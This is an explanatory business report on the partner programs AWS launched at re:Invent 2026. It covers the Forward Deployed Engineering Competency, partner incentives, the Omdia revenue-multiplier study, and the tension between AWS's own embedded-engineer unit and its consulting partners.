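# AWS partner programs for agentic AI launched at re:Invent 2026

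## AWS partners and the launches of re:Invent 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, rents out computing power, storage, databases and access to AI models. *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production* (Haranas, 2026) reports that its sales reached $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39 percent from a year earlier. AWS sells much of this directly, but it also depends on outside companies that resell its cloud, build systems on it, run those systems for customers or write software for it. A company that enrolls in the AWS Partner Network to do such work is an AWS partner. Partners range from global consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte to very small firms. *AWS re:Invent 2026* (Millward, 2026) cites a count of more than 140,000 partners from CRN, a trade magazine for technology resellers and consultancies.

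re:Invent is AWS's yearly conference in Las Vegas. At the 2026 edition, which opened on 30 November, AWS launched a batch of programs and tools for partners, and with most of them it wants to get partners selling and delivering AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks with tools, with little step-by-step human direction. Most of the public detail about these launches comes from AWS executives and partners who spoke to CRN. AWS wants partners to bring in more cloud spending, and partners want AWS's sales leads and funding, so both have a commercial interest in what they say.

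### How a partner earns money

A retailer might want to move its stock records to AWS and then add an agent that reorders goods. A partner can resell the AWS services to the retailer and keep the difference between what it pays AWS and what the retailer pays it. It can also charge project fees for planning and carrying out the move and for building the agent. Once the system is running, the partner can operate it for a recurring fee as a managed service provider (MSP). A different partner might sell the retailer forecasting software through AWS Marketplace, AWS's online store for third-party software, data and services, and the charge would appear on the retailer's AWS bill.

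AWS also pays partners incentives, which matter a good deal to resellers because, according to the industry blog Smarter MSP, margins on plain cloud resale are typically thin. CRN's *AWS Partners ‘Are The Lifeblood,’ Says CEO Garman* (2025) describes the rules AWS introduced on 1 January 2026. A reseller earns one incentive if its whole AWS resale business grows; AWS previously paid for growth in single accounts or part of the portfolio. The reseller earns another incentive for each new customer.

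Large customers often commit to spending in advance in return for lower prices. AWS now gives resellers a mix of discount and cash on these contracts. A partner can also register a deal it has been working on, and AWS then pays it a higher incentive than it pays a rival that later offers a lower price. Above a multimillion-dollar threshold, AWS may take the contract itself, though it promised to pay partners for their part in the sale.

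### Tiers, competencies and joint selling

A partner's standing in the network partly determines how much of this money and help it can get. Partners are ranked by tier, and Advanced and Premier are the upper tiers for services firms. A competency is a badge showing that AWS has checked a partner's skills and customer work in one field, such as AI, data or migration. AWS says 137 partners gained or renewed a competency or the managed service provider designation in October 2026. Bains (2025) reported in *Powering Next-Level Partner Success*, on AWS's partner blog, that the AI Competency, which AWS created in March 2024, had grown from 45 holders to 360 by late 2025.

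A competency helps a partner market itself and gives it access to funding, including market development funds (MDF), which AWS gives partners for marketing. Bains said the AI Competency already came with $50,000 in MDF and announced another $25,000 in 2026 for qualifying partners in new categories for agent work. Partners with the competency for Amazon Connect, AWS's contact center product, get MDF, dedicated co-selling support and money from the Migration Acceleration Program, which funds moving systems onto AWS. The main new competency of 2026, Forward Deployed Engineering, is open only to Advanced and Premier partners.

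Co-selling means that AWS's sales staff and a partner pursue the same customer together. In a 2024 study by the research firm Canalys that AWS publishes, 65 percent of partners reported higher close rates when they co-sold, and 54 percent reported larger deals. Bains also credits Canalys with the finding that partners who actively co-sell grow their revenue 51 percent faster. These figures show an association, and some of the difference in growth could arise because AWS's salespeople have reason to team up with partners that are already growing.

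Partners handle most of their dealings with AWS in Partner Central, a portal where they register deals, apply for funding and manage their standing. At re:Invent 2025, AWS moved the portal into the console that customers use to run their cloud, and let partners connect their own business software to the portal.

Partners often use two AWS products in their agent work. Amazon Bedrock gives customers access to AI models from several companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and AWS resellers and distributors can resell it. Joshua Corb, chief executive of Basis, an Advanced partner, told CRN in 2025 that Bedrock's single interface had cut the time needed to try out a new model for a client from a week or two to about a day. AgentCore is the part of Bedrock for running, connecting and controlling agents. In the same article, AWS chief executive Matt Garman stressed that developers can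 use AgentCore with models and frameworks from other companies, including Google's Gemini. *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026) reported that, since re:Invent 2026, agents can also use AgentCore to buy certain products in AWS Marketplace.

### The $7.13 study

AWS usually makes the financial case for being a partner by citing *AWS Partner Ecosystem Multiplier*, a study published by the research firm Omdia in December 2025. Omdia estimates that a partner can earn up to $7.13 in services revenue over three years for every $1 of AWS technology sold to a customer. It attributes 26.9 percent of this revenue to building systems, 18.1 percent to designing them and 17.8 percent to managing them. A partner that sold $1 million of AWS technology and earned the maximum would therefore take in about $1.9 million for building and $1.3 million for managing. Omdia estimates that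 61 percent of the revenue comes after the customer has bought the technology, which helps explain why AWS steers partners toward long-running services.

The words "up to" mark a ceiling, and most partners are well below it. Omdia sorts partners into four groups by the breadth of their services, and Bains, in *Maximizing Value Through the AWS Partner Network*, gives the result for each:

| Group | Services revenue per $1 of AWS sold |
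|---|---|
| Focused | $1.26 |
| Multi-category | $3.26 |
| Progressive | $5.78 |
| Expert | $7.13 |

Focused partners are typically small firms that do one narrow line of work, mostly for small or medium-sized customers. Expert partners cover everything from initial advice to daily operation, and Omdia says they make up 31 percent of AWS's partner base. The ceiling also varies by region, and Omdia's *Partner Ecosystem Multiplier* (2026) puts it at only $4.07 for Asia-Pacific and Japan.

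The study is based on interviews with 35 partners, according to Citizen Digital's *Report shows Kenya’s cloud firms can multiply AWS revenue 7 times* (2025). That is a small sample for estimates about a network of 140,000 firms. Citizen Digital also quotes Omdia's warning that the multiplier describes revenue "as opposed to margins or profitability". The study gives no figure for how much a consultancy that bills $7 for each dollar of AWS keeps after paying its engineers.

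Omdia labels the Asia-Pacific edition of the study as commissioned research and names AWS as the sponsor. The notice on the global edition lists no sponsor, but AWS distributes that edition. Canalys carried out the 2022 predecessor to help AWS measure the same ratio. It is therefore fair to treat the $7.13 figure as AWS's.

Garman told CRN in 2025 that the multiple had been $4 or $5 "just a couple of years ago", but AWS's blog gives $6.40 for 2022. According to AWS's published studies, the maximum rose about 11 percent in three years.

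### Why AWS wants partners for agents

Customers need more help with agents than with storage because, as Garman explained, a working AI system is harder to build than a trial version. Before a company can rely on an agent in daily business, it has to change how its staff work and settle questions of security, privacy and scale. The answers depend on the industry and the company, and Garman said that the expertise to find them increasingly "lives in our partner ecosystem". AWS, like any cloud company, also has a commercial reason to help customers move beyond trials, since an agent in daily use keeps generating charges while an abandoned trial uses little computing.

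AWS also lacks the people to do all of this itself. Ruba Borno, who heads its work with partners, said in October that there was "absolutely more demand than supply" for engineers who build agents inside a customer's team (Haranas, 2026, *AWS’ $1B FDE Push*).

Millward reports that AWS's chief marketing officer, Julia White, told a press conference at re:Invent that over the past year customers had been "just shoving" AI and agents into their existing processes. This had brought them some results, White said, "but not exponential results". She advised companies to start from a blank sheet and ask what they would build today, given what agents can do. She saw "huge demand" for partners who help customers change their business processes along with the technology.

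White gave no figures for the disappointing results or the demand. The admission is still somewhat credible, because a marketing chief has little reason to volunteer that customers have gained less than they hoped from a product the company is selling hard. The claim of demand deserves more caution, because redesigning a business process is a bigger and more expensive project than adding an agent to the old one, and an audience of consultancies would like to hear that customers want it.

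Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology, a reseller and consultancy with $20 billion in revenue, described demand for more modest services. He told CRN that his company assesses whether customers have the technical groundwork for AI, including whether a given system belongs in the cloud. It also sees business in helping customers track their AI costs. Bushman compared the present to around 2017, when companies that had moved to the cloud in a hurry were shocked by their first bills.

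### What AWS launched

CRN published two roundups of the conference, both by Haranas (2026). *AWS’ 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026*, published on 1 December, covers ten launches for partners. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, published on 4 December, covers eight launches of all kinds, including chips, AI models and partner tools. The table separates what AWS made for partners from products that any customer can use.

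| Launch | What it is | CRN roundup |
|---|---|---|
| **For partners** | | |
| Forward Deployed Engineering Competency | Badge for firms that get agents into daily use | 1 December |
| Account Mapping and Planning | Tool that compares a partner's sales targets with AWS's records | 1 December |
| Demand Center | Marketing campaigns and MDF requests inside Partner Central | Both |
| Revenue Measurement | Monthly figures for the AWS spending each partner drives | 1 December |
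| Migration Acceleration Program in AWS Transform | Migration funding inside AWS's agent-based migration tool | 1 December |
| Security Health Improvement Program | Program for improving customers' security | 1 December |
| AWS Marketplace changes | New ways to find and buy software | 1 December |
| Data-as-a-Service | Sale of datasets through AWS Marketplace | 4 December |
| **Products** | | |
| Amplify | Hosting, database and log-in for new web and mobile apps | Both |
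| Ergo | AWS's first in-house AI model with downloadable weights | 4 December |
| Greenlight | Service that turns written rules into fixed limits on agents | 4 December |
| Trainium3SR | Chip system for faster output from AI models | 4 December |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock | OpenAI's model for finding and fixing security flaws | 4 December |

The two groups overlap somewhat. Haranas counts Amplify among the ten partner launches, although AWS designed it for developers in general. Partners benefit from it mainly by building client applications faster. Of everything in the table, Revenue Measurement may reach the most partners, because AWS plans to pay incentives based on its figures starting in 2027.

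Julia Chen, the AWS vice president in charge of partner programs, told CRN that the launches were meant to make it "easier, faster and more profitable" for partners to do business with AWS. Many of the launches continue work from the year before. At re:Invent 2025, AWS introduced an AI assistant that helped customers search AWS Marketplace, and in 2026 it extended the assistant to purchases. In 2025 it also expanded the Migration Acceleration Program to pay for AI features that partners add while modernizing old systems, and it is now moving the program's paperwork and payments into a single workflow run with agents. AWS had also promised AI agents for Marketing Central, the partners' marketing tool, which Demand Center has now replaced. The Forward Deployed Engineering Competency has no counterpart among the partner launches Bains described in 2025.

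## The Forward Deployed Engineering Competency

A forward deployed engineer (FDE) works inside a customer's team to build a system and put it into use. The data software company Palantir popularized the role, and AI companies have adopted it because many customers try out an agent but never deploy it. Channel Dive, a trade publication for resellers, cites research from MIT's NANDA initiative that found 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on the business. AWS set up its own $1 billion organization of FDEs in June 2026. At re:Invent, it launched the Forward Deployed Engineering Competency, through which it also vouches for partners that do this work. AWS's Julia Chen told Haranas that AWS checks a partner's individual engineers, the technology they reuse from project to project, and the partner's processes and governance.

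### Entry conditions

The competency is for services firms. AWS requires each applicant to:

- be an Advanced or Premier partner
- hold both the AI Competency and the Data Competency already
- have a dedicated FDE practice whose engineers hold AWS credentials
- show customer work that it has carried out on AWS
- show a delivery method that it can repeat from one customer to the next

Haranas gives no minimum number of engineers or projects, so a "dedicated practice" could mean half a dozen people or a hundred.

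The AI Competency is itself a substantial hurdle. AWS tells services firms to reach the Advanced tier before applying, so the tier condition excludes almost no firm that already holds the competency. 10Pearls, a software consultancy that holds it, says it first assessed itself against AWS's checklists. It describes a four-stage evaluation of its AI practice, certifications and production AI systems. Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the consultancy Caylent, said in CRN's *AWS Launches ‘Important’ Agentic AI Competency To Elevate Partners* that a third party reviews the evidence.

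In November 2025 AWS renamed its Generative AI Competency the AI Competency and added three categories for work on agents. *New Agentic AI Categories for AWS AI Competency Partners* (Dally, Rojo and Butler) distinguishes them by what the partner supplies. Agentic AI Applications covers finished agents that carry out business tasks. Agentic AI Tools covers the platforms and frameworks that customers use to build and manage their own agents. Agentic AI Consulting Services covers advice, development and ongoing support.

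AWS (2025) named 60 partners across the three categories and called the launch the largest of its kind to date. The 60 included consultancies such as Accenture, Deloitte and Caylent, and many software companies, including Anthropic, Databricks and Snowflake. The software companies can go on to the FDE Competency only if they also qualify as services partners.

Few firms are eligible. RapidScale (2026), a cloud services provider, said in July that it was one of only 147 partners worldwide with the consulting category, or about one in every 950 companies in the network. The pool may be somewhat larger, because Haranas mentions the AI Competency without specifying a category and some services firms hold it for generative AI work. But every applicant also needs the Data Competency, which AWS recently renamed from the Data and Analytics Competency and expanded with two database categories. The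 requirement is sensible because an agent that reads outdated records will act on them.

AWS has automated part of the application process. Chen told Haranas that using AI agents for the review cuts processing time by 70 percent, but the figure dates from 2025, when Dally and colleagues gave it as "up to 70%" for AI Competency applications. AWS used the same wording in its post on that year's re:Invent. The reduction applies only to processing the application. Partners still have to collect evidence, get their engineers through AWS's tests and build what Chen calls a harness.

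### The harness

AWS expects every partner-led FDE project to produce a reusable harness, which the partner owns permanently. Here, a harness is the software and structured knowledge around an AI model that equip it for a particular kind of work. A partner builds much of the harness for one customer and should then need less time for the next customer. Chen listed five parts of a harness without defining them, but most are standard industry terms.

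Suppose a partner builds a claims agent for a car insurer. A driver reports a dented door and uploads photos and a repair estimate. The agent has to check whether the policy covers the damage, compare the estimate with normal repair prices, approve small claims and send the rest to a claims handler.

The partner might begin with a domain ontology, a formal description of the things a business deals with and how they relate. For the insurer, it would define policies, drivers, vehicles and claims, and specify that each claim belongs to one policy. It would also separate the date of an accident from the date the driver reported it. An agent that confused these dates could refuse a valid claim because the policy had lapsed in between. Another car insurer could reuse much of this ontology. AI Engineer's *Forward deployed engineering* gives a similar example from Kevin Bai, formerly of Palantir.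 Once Palantir's platform has a representation of a warehouse, several applications can use it, though the engineer still has to learn what decision the warehouse operator needs to make.

While an ontology defines claims in general, a context graph connects the actual records. It might link the dented door to the driver's policy, the garage, an earlier claim for the same door and a handler's note on why the insurer paid it. The agent could then detect that the insurer had already paid for this dent. "Context graph" is the loosest of Chen's terms. The closest thing AWS has described is the knowledge graph its own FDEs build for customers. According to Amazon, they connect a company's data sources and use AI to produce a graph for agents to reason over, with controls and a version history.

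The agent also needs access to the insurer's systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server offers a set of actions, such as looking up a policy or creating a payment, in a form that any compatible agent can use. A partner that writes a server for a popular claims program can reuse it at every insurer that runs the program. AWS says that the consultancy Genpact built an MCP server for Kinaxis, a maker of supply chain planning software, and that this cut the time needed to connect the software from 12 weeks to three days. That figure is promotional and covers one step of a project, but it suggests where reuse could save a lot of time.

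An evaluation framework is a set of tests for whether the agent works well enough. The partner could run the claims agent on 1,000 old claims and compare its decisions with the handlers' decisions. It would want to count wrong approvals separately from unnecessary referrals to a handler, because a wrong approval costs the insurer more. The tests can also be wrong. AWS describes a media company whose automated system for evaluating customer service was only 66.67 percent accurate until the consultancy TEKsystems reworked it.

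Once the agent is live, the insurer needs agent operating tools: a log of the agent's decisions, alerts, limits on what it may do and a way to stop it. Fenergo, which sells compliance software to financial firms, has built a layer of such tools on Bedrock. AWS says the layer makes every agent decision traceable and ready for audit. With such a log, a claims handler could answer a driver's complaint by looking up which records the agent read and which rule it applied.

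Chen also expects partners to build agents for their own engineers, such as one that proposes design decisions during a project.

The partner could reuse the MCP server for the next insurer almost unchanged, but the context graph contains the first insurer's records and can't be reused. The insurer's rules for spotting fraud are a harder case because they would be valuable to the partner in its next project, but the insurer would not want a competitor to have them. Chen says the partner owns the harness, whereas Amazon promises customers of its own FDEs that expertise in their field will be in the customer's code. A contract can reconcile the two by separating general tools from the customer's knowledge. Chen did not explain where AWS thinks partners should draw that line, so customers should settle it before work begins.

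### Credentials for individual engineers

AWS introduced credentials for partners' engineers in October 2026 on its training site, Skill Builder. The three pathways, Ground, Orchestrate and Prove, each have two levels, FDE Validated and FDE Advanced. The table lists the subjects as Haranas reported them, and its last column continues the insurer example.

| Pathway | Subjects | A task at the insurer |
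|---|---|---|
| Ground | Company data and systems, ontologies, business context | Connect the policy and claims records and define their terms |
| Orchestrate | Agents, tools, workflows, identity, recovery | Make sure that a system failure halfway through a claim does not lead to a double payment |
| Prove | Evaluation, observability, security, policy, human control | Show that the agent decides old claims correctly and refers doubtful ones to a handler |

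"Observability" means that engineers can see what a running system is doing and why.

Engineers earn the credentials by doing practical work in environments that AWS sets up, not just by completing a course or passing a multiple-choice test. This is stricter than AWS's earlier badge for technical work on agents, which partners' staff could earn by completing a learning plan. AWS says it holds partners to the same standard as its own FDE teams. Practical tests are better evidence of skill than course attendance, although the environments AWS prepares are probably tidier than customers' older systems.

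Hunt told Haranas that the pathways give Caylent "a clear framework" for developing its engineers' skills and choosing the right people for each project. Caylent has invested more in this kind of work than most partners. *AWS Star Caylent's FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Caylent has about 125 FDEs and plans to move another 200 architects and engineers into the role after training.

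Caylent's chief executive, Val Henderson, said it would be easy to "slap an FDE title" on existing staff. She looks for people who combine engineering skill and fluency in AI with "a very high customer IQ". AWS describes its pathways as technical, and none covers persuading a skeptical claims department to change how it works. AWS has to rely on the partner's past projects for evidence of that skill.

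### Production in 45 to 90 days

Chen said AWS expects FDE projects, its own and its partners', to reach production in 45 to 90 days. In October, AWS's Ruba Borno promised under the slogan "Live in 45" only that customers would "get value" in 45 days, which a good trial version might already give them. Channel Dive reported in the summer that AWS's own FDEs work in teams of five or six on 45-day sprints, so the target may have started as a planning unit, with 90 days equal to two sprints. Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*, on AWS's partner blog, promises working systems "in days, not months", but the upper end of Chen's range is about three months.

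Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology (WWT) told Haranas that the 90-day target sounds short but is possible. He said that by the time AWS brings in FDEs, customers have already decided where the system will run and which model it will use, such as one from Anthropic or OpenAI on Bedrock. WWT plans to apply for the competency, so it has reason to agree with AWS, but his argument is sound. It also means that the 90 days start after those decisions, so a company that still has to choose a cloud and a model could wait much longer than 90 days after its first meeting with a partner.

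Setting up rules for controlling agents can also take time. According to AWS's partner blog, 74 percent of companies plan to deploy agents by 2027, but only 21 percent have mature governance for them. The same blog promotes partners that can compress "months of setup into weeks", which implies that a company without such rules would normally need months to set them up. An insurer that hasn't decided which payments an agent may approve will struggle to meet a 45-day deadline, however good the engineers are.

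Chen also did not define "production", and the definition matters. The claims agent might count as in production once it handles cracked windshields in one region, with a person confirming every payment, or only once it handles most car claims on its own, which is a far bigger job. Francessca Vasquez, who runs AWS's FDE organization, told Channel Dive that proving an agent can automate a task differs from building a system that a regulated business can operate. By that standard, the windshield agent would qualify only if the insurer could rely on it in daily work and account for its decisions. Customers would benefit from writing such a test into the contract.

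Haranas's article on the launch names no partner that has earned the competency and gives no completion times from past projects. There is some related evidence, most of it from AWS. In Amazon's announcement of the FDE organization, the chief information officer of the National Football League said that AWS's engineers had helped it launch products for fans "in just weeks". The league could reasonably move faster than an insurer, because a mistake in a fantasy football app does less harm than a wrongly refused claim.

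AWS's *Production-ready in months* (2026) gives a similar range for partners, reporting that a separate public sector program takes them from concept to deployed agent in 60 to 90 days. One of these partners, Grupo TX, built a government service agent that reduced call center volume by 35 percent. AWS stresses that real customers are using these systems in production. But AWS chose the success stories itself, and one of its headline results, an 82 percent gain in speed at ELAD Software Systems, is for proofs of concept.

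Caylent's best-known project does not settle the question either. It built a system on Bedrock that helps engineers at Smarsh, a compliance software firm, write, test and review code. Haranas reports that in its first year the system freed as much as $10 million worth of staff capacity and cut the share of defects that slipped through testing by 40 percent, but he does not report how long Smarsh waited before the system was in daily use. Henderson said reworking a customer's workflows takes time, though she thinks skipping this step makes a project take even longer. AWS's marketing chief also wants customers to rethink their processes from scratch, which few large companies could do in 45 days.

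AWS has also published comparisons for AI Competency partners, but the figures differ slightly between sources. Dally and colleagues quote Borno as saying that these partners' customers implement production systems 25 percent faster. Chen told CRN that the customers were 25 percent more likely to move from a trial into production, and CRN, citing AWS, adds that their projects launch 30 days sooner on average. Caylent's *What Dr. Ruba Borno’s 2025 re:Invent Keynote Means for AWS Partners* gives the figures as 30 percent more likely to reach production and 25 percent faster.

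If "25 percent faster" means 25 percent less time, and that saving is the 30 days, an ordinary project would take 120 days and one with an AI Competency partner would take 90. The slow end of the new target would then be no faster than what these partners already achieve. However, AWS has not explained how it made the comparisons, and customers who hire a specialist may already be better prepared. The evidence makes 90 days believable for a narrow agent at a company that has its data and rules in order. It supports 45 days much less, except perhaps for a first working version.

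### What partners expect to gain

Bushman gave two reasons for WWT to apply. The competency "unlocks funding mechanisms", and AWS will bring partners that hold it into deals that AWS staff have started. WWT has set up a Forward Deployed Unit, which places engineers and product specialists in customers' teams, so it would be seeking AWS's backing for a business it is already building.

Chen said the $1 billion AWS has committed to forward deployed engineering also covers projects that partners deliver alone or with AWS. Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) lists marketing funds, cash, credits and allocations to partners among the uses of the money. Neither Chen nor Bushman gave an amount per partner. For a rough comparison, the AI Competency comes with at most $75,000 in marketing funds in 2026, which is less than many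 experienced American engineers earn in a year.

The deals are probably worth more than the funds. Chen said in 2025 that AWS promotes AI Competency holders to its salespeople, who call on them when a sale needs a partner. She also cited an AWS study in which 87 percent of customers considered competencies when choosing a partner. Hunt said the AI Competency gave Caylent priority access to AWS's Generative AI Innovation Center, which builds AI systems with customers, and a chance to work alongside AWS's specialists. He said this let Caylent bring new capabilities to market much earlier. If the FDE Competency brings similar access, holders would hear about new AWS products and new customers before their rivals do.

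Partners also take on some risk, because they have to pay for training and a harness before they know how much work will follow. Pricing could add to that risk. Constellation Research reports that AWS charges a fixed price for an outcome on its own FDE projects instead of billing by the hour. If customers come to expect the same from partners, a firm that plans for 45 days and needs 90 will roughly double its labor costs without earning any more.

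Partners can also do this work without the competency. Jay Modh, chief executive of the Premier partner Intuitive.AI, told Haranas in October that his firm had deployed about 42 FDEs within a month on projects for Fortune 100 companies. The firm was investing and selling jointly with AWS almost two months before the competency existed.

### Who is shut out

The conditions exclude most of the network. A local consultancy below the Advanced tier cannot apply, even if it has built several good agents for insurers. The same is true of an AI specialist without the Data Competency, and of a firm whose engineers have worked inside customers' teams for years but only on Microsoft's or Google's cloud.

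Size is also a barrier. A firm with a dozen engineers that copied AWS's teams of five or six would have to commit about half its engineers to one customer. Pinapala describes the partner version of the FDE model as being for "strategic consulting partners", so it seems not to be aimed at small resellers. When Channel Dive asked in the summer how regional firms could take part, Vasquez said that teams normally consisted of AWS engineers, alone or with partners. She could "envision" partner-led projects but added, "I don't think we're fully there yet". Five months later, AWS has a badge for partner-led projects, but it has not made it easier for regional firms to take part.

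Smaller partners can still benefit from the training. AWS offers the three pathways to its partners in general, so an engineer at a small firm could earn a credential and the firm could show it to customers. The firm would not get the funding or sales leads that come with the competency.

Qualifying is also harder for newcomers, because they need finished projects and AWS will steer some new projects to firms that have already qualified. AWS addresses this problem in its new program for Direct Connect, a service that links companies' own networks to AWS, by letting partners join at a first level on technical ability alone and move up as they win customers. Chen did not describe a similar first level for the FDE Competency.

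## AWS's own engineers and the question of competition with partners

AWS announced its own Forward Deployed Engineering organization on 30 June 2026, five months before it launched a partner competency in the same work. It committed an initial $1 billion, about two days of AWS's third-quarter revenue. AWS's consulting partners earn much of their revenue by building systems for customers, so they have reason to ask whether the new organization will bring them business or take it away.

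### What AWS's engineers do

Francessca Vasquez, who runs the organization, told Channel Dive that it is a business unit within AWS, not a separate company. AWS is moving the team from its Generative AI Innovation Center into the new unit. The center grew about three years ago out of a machine learning lab that AWS set up in 2017. According to Amazon, the center's engineers worked on thousands of customer projects. One project helped the ride-hailing company Lyft resolve drivers' support issues 87 percent faster.

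AWS plans to grow the unit quickly. Constellation Research reported that it would start with hundreds of engineers. Bensinger (2026) reports in *Amazon’s AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers* that AWS eventually wants "thousands" of employees there, some hired from outside and others moved from elsewhere in the company.

AWS calls its method AI 45. It allows 45 minutes to reach an idea, 45 hours to build a prototype and 45 days for the whole engagement, although the length of the engagement varies with the project. A team of five or six engineers works with the customer's business, engineering and security staff. The engineers use AI agents at every stage of development, and direct and check the agents' work. In almost every project, AWS also intends to install a semantic layer, the software that produces the knowledge graph for the customer's agents.

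Some projects involve machines as well as software. *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI* (Stevens, 2026) covers a re:Invent interview with Alla Simoneau, who leads the unit's work on physical AI. She said the hard part is getting data, models and hardware to work as one system. A small model on the device makes decisions in real time, and unusual cases go to the cloud, where engineers use them to retrain the model. Simoneau described her team as "an extended bench" for the customer's scientists and engineers. The interviewer, theCUBE, is a paid media partner of re:Invent.

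AWS promises that customers will be able to manage on their own when an engagement ends. The customer's engineers first watch, then build alongside the AWS team, and finally run the system themselves. Amazon says customers keep the finished system, its documentation and runbooks, which are step-by-step operating instructions. CIO Dive adds that AI agents remain in place after the AWS engineers leave, to help the customer continue the work.

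However, Constellation Research also reported that AWS's engineers are likely to stay engaged with customers to take on further projects. This is compatible with AWS's promise of self-sufficiency, since a car insurer could run its claims agent alone and still hire AWS to build another for detecting fraud. A consultancy that hoped to build the second agent would then lose that work to AWS.

### Three ways to deliver a project

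AWS now offers three arrangements. It could send the insurer a team of only its own engineers, or form a joint team with a consultancy, perhaps the one that already maintains the insurer's policy records. On the joint team, AWS's engineers might build the agent while the consultancy's engineers connect it to systems they know. In the third arrangement, the consultancy runs the project with its own AWS-credentialed engineers and keeps the harness for its next client.

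Vasquez expected customers to prefer joint teams to AWS-only ones, because most already work with a partner. Taimur Rashid, a managing director in her organization, said in CRN's *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead* that partners first have to learn AWS's method and can then deliver projects with AWS for customers they share. Neither executive explained who signs the contract in a joint project or how AWS and the partner divide the fee.

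The partner-led model is for a narrower group. Pinapala describes it as building dedicated engineering teams inside "leading partners".

The $1 billion pays for all three arrangements, Chen told Haranas, but AWS has not disclosed how it divides the money. If AWS spent $900 million on its own engineers and shared the rest equally among the 147 firms that were in its consulting category for agents in July, each firm would get about $680,000. An even split between AWS and those partners would give each firm $3.4 million. Partners would receive some of their share as training rather than cash, because AWS has set aside part of the $1 billion to teach them its methods.

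### Why partners might worry

Channel Dive asked whether AWS was "setting the table for partners or eating their lunch". AWS's engineers both design and build systems, and these two kinds of work together account for 45 percent of partners' services revenue in Omdia's study. A customer that can run its agents without help also has less need to pay a partner to manage them.

AWS may also be able to charge less than consultancies. TBR, a technology research firm, predicts in *Forward-deployed Engineers* that embedded engineers will probably be a loss leader for technology vendors. Vendors can recover the engineers' cost later through cloud use, software sales or contract renewals, while consultancies usually have to cover it with fees.

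Suppose the insurer's claims agent takes $500,000 of engineers' time. A consultancy has to charge more than that to make a profit. AWS could charge $300,000 if it expected to make more than $200,000 in profit from the insurer's cloud use over the next few years. TBR's forecast is about vendors in general, and TBR does not report that AWS has undercut a partner. But a rival bidder would find such a subsidy hard to detect, because AWS charges a fixed price for an outcome.

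Another concern is that AWS controls introductions to customers. Amazon tells customers interested in its engineers to contact their AWS account team. Partners also rely on AWS salespeople for leads, so the same person could recommend a consultancy to a customer or offer an AWS team. Joint selling is less valuable to partners if AWS keeps the best projects for itself.

The worry is greatest for firms that serve large companies. Amazon says the organization is particularly suited to regulated industries, financial services and government, and its first customers include Southwest Airlines and the National Basketball Association. A national firm that works for banks and insurers could often bid against an AWS team, while a small consultancy that builds agents for local dentists is unlikely to.

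### How AWS and its partners answer

AWS executives say AWS and its partners contribute different things. Rashid told CRN that AWS brings software engineering, applied science and three years of experience from the Innovation Center, while partners have "existing relationships, industry depth and operational reach". AWS's Brian Mitchell made the same argument to Constellation Research and said the program does not compete with partners.

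This division of labor is plausible in the insurer's case, where a consultancy may know decades of exceptions in the claims rules that an AWS engineer would have to discover. But it may not last, because AWS is hiring people with industry knowledge and its engineers will learn more about insurance with every insurer they work for. Partners are also training their staff to do the engineering that Rashid lists as AWS's contribution.

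Ruba Borno, who heads AWS's work with partners, has a stronger argument when she says that demand exceeds supply. If AWS had 2,000 engineers working in teams of six, with no breaks between 45-day projects, they could finish about 2,700 projects a year. That is small compared with AWS's network of more than 140,000 partner companies, each with its own customers.

People outside AWS agree that these engineers are scarce. Gartner analyst Alex Coqueiro told CIO Dive that there isn't enough talent to meet the hiring plans of AWS and Microsoft alone. Andrew Palmer, a chief information officer at the insurer Liberty Mutual, said it was "very hard to compete" for Anthropic's attention because so many companies want its help. Liberty Mutual is developing its own staff instead.

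A shortage makes partners less likely to run out of work, but it doesn't stop AWS from taking a project that a partner wanted. The shortage also raises partners' costs. Bensinger cites a LinkedIn report that demand for forward deployed engineers and similar roles grew 42-fold from 2023 to 2025. A consultancy that trains an engineer in AWS's methods could lose that person to AWS.

Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of the Texas-based Premier partner BizCloud Experts, is the unit's most enthusiastic defender among partners. Haranas (2026), in *AWS’ Forward Deployed Engineers Is A ‘Force Multiplier For Partners’*, quotes him calling it "not a competitor to partners". Noorizadeh expects AWS to run short prototyping cycles that help customers find a workable solution. Somebody then has to deploy it across the customer's company, and he expects AWS to bring in partners and sell with them.

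Noorizadeh's argument depends on AWS stopping at an early stage, but Amazon promises to go well beyond a prototype and put systems into production. After AWS launches a claims agent in one region, BizCloud could still have plenty to do, such as connecting the agent to systems in other regions and training hundreds of claims handlers. But AWS could keep this work too if its engineers stay for further projects. Noorizadeh also has ties to AWS, where he worked for four years before joining BizCloud in April, and BizCloud plans to work with the unit.

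Intuitive.AI's work with AWS is more concrete evidence that AWS needs outside help. Jay Modh told Haranas that the firm was "helping AWS", and the 42 engineers it deployed in one month would fill seven teams of six. This is one firm's own figure, and Modh did not say who led the projects. If AWS leads them, Intuitive.AI gets paid work but may have less control over the customer relationship than on its own projects.

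No partner appears to have objected on the record. BizCloud, Intuitive.AI, Caylent and World Wide Technology have all welcomed AWS's move into this work, and Channel Dive quoted only Vasquez in reply to its question about AWS taking partners' business. Their support deserves some weight because Intuitive.AI and Caylent have put many of their own people into the role. We can infer little from other partners' silence, since a firm that depends on AWS for leads and funding has good reason to keep its complaints private.

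### What independent analysts expect

The analysts who have examined the trend do not think vendors will push consultancies out. TBR acknowledges that friction is possible but expects vendors to keep relying on partners to reach many customers. It describes AWS's approach as combining internal investment with trained consulting partners who expand delivery. It thinks vendors will use their own engineers mainly for selected customers, where they can learn how to improve their products.

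TBR also thinks consultancies are better placed to handle the human side of a project. An insurer that introduces an AI claims agent has to decide who can overrule it and who is responsible for its mistakes, and its claims handlers have to change how they work. A technically sound agent can fail if nobody settles these matters.

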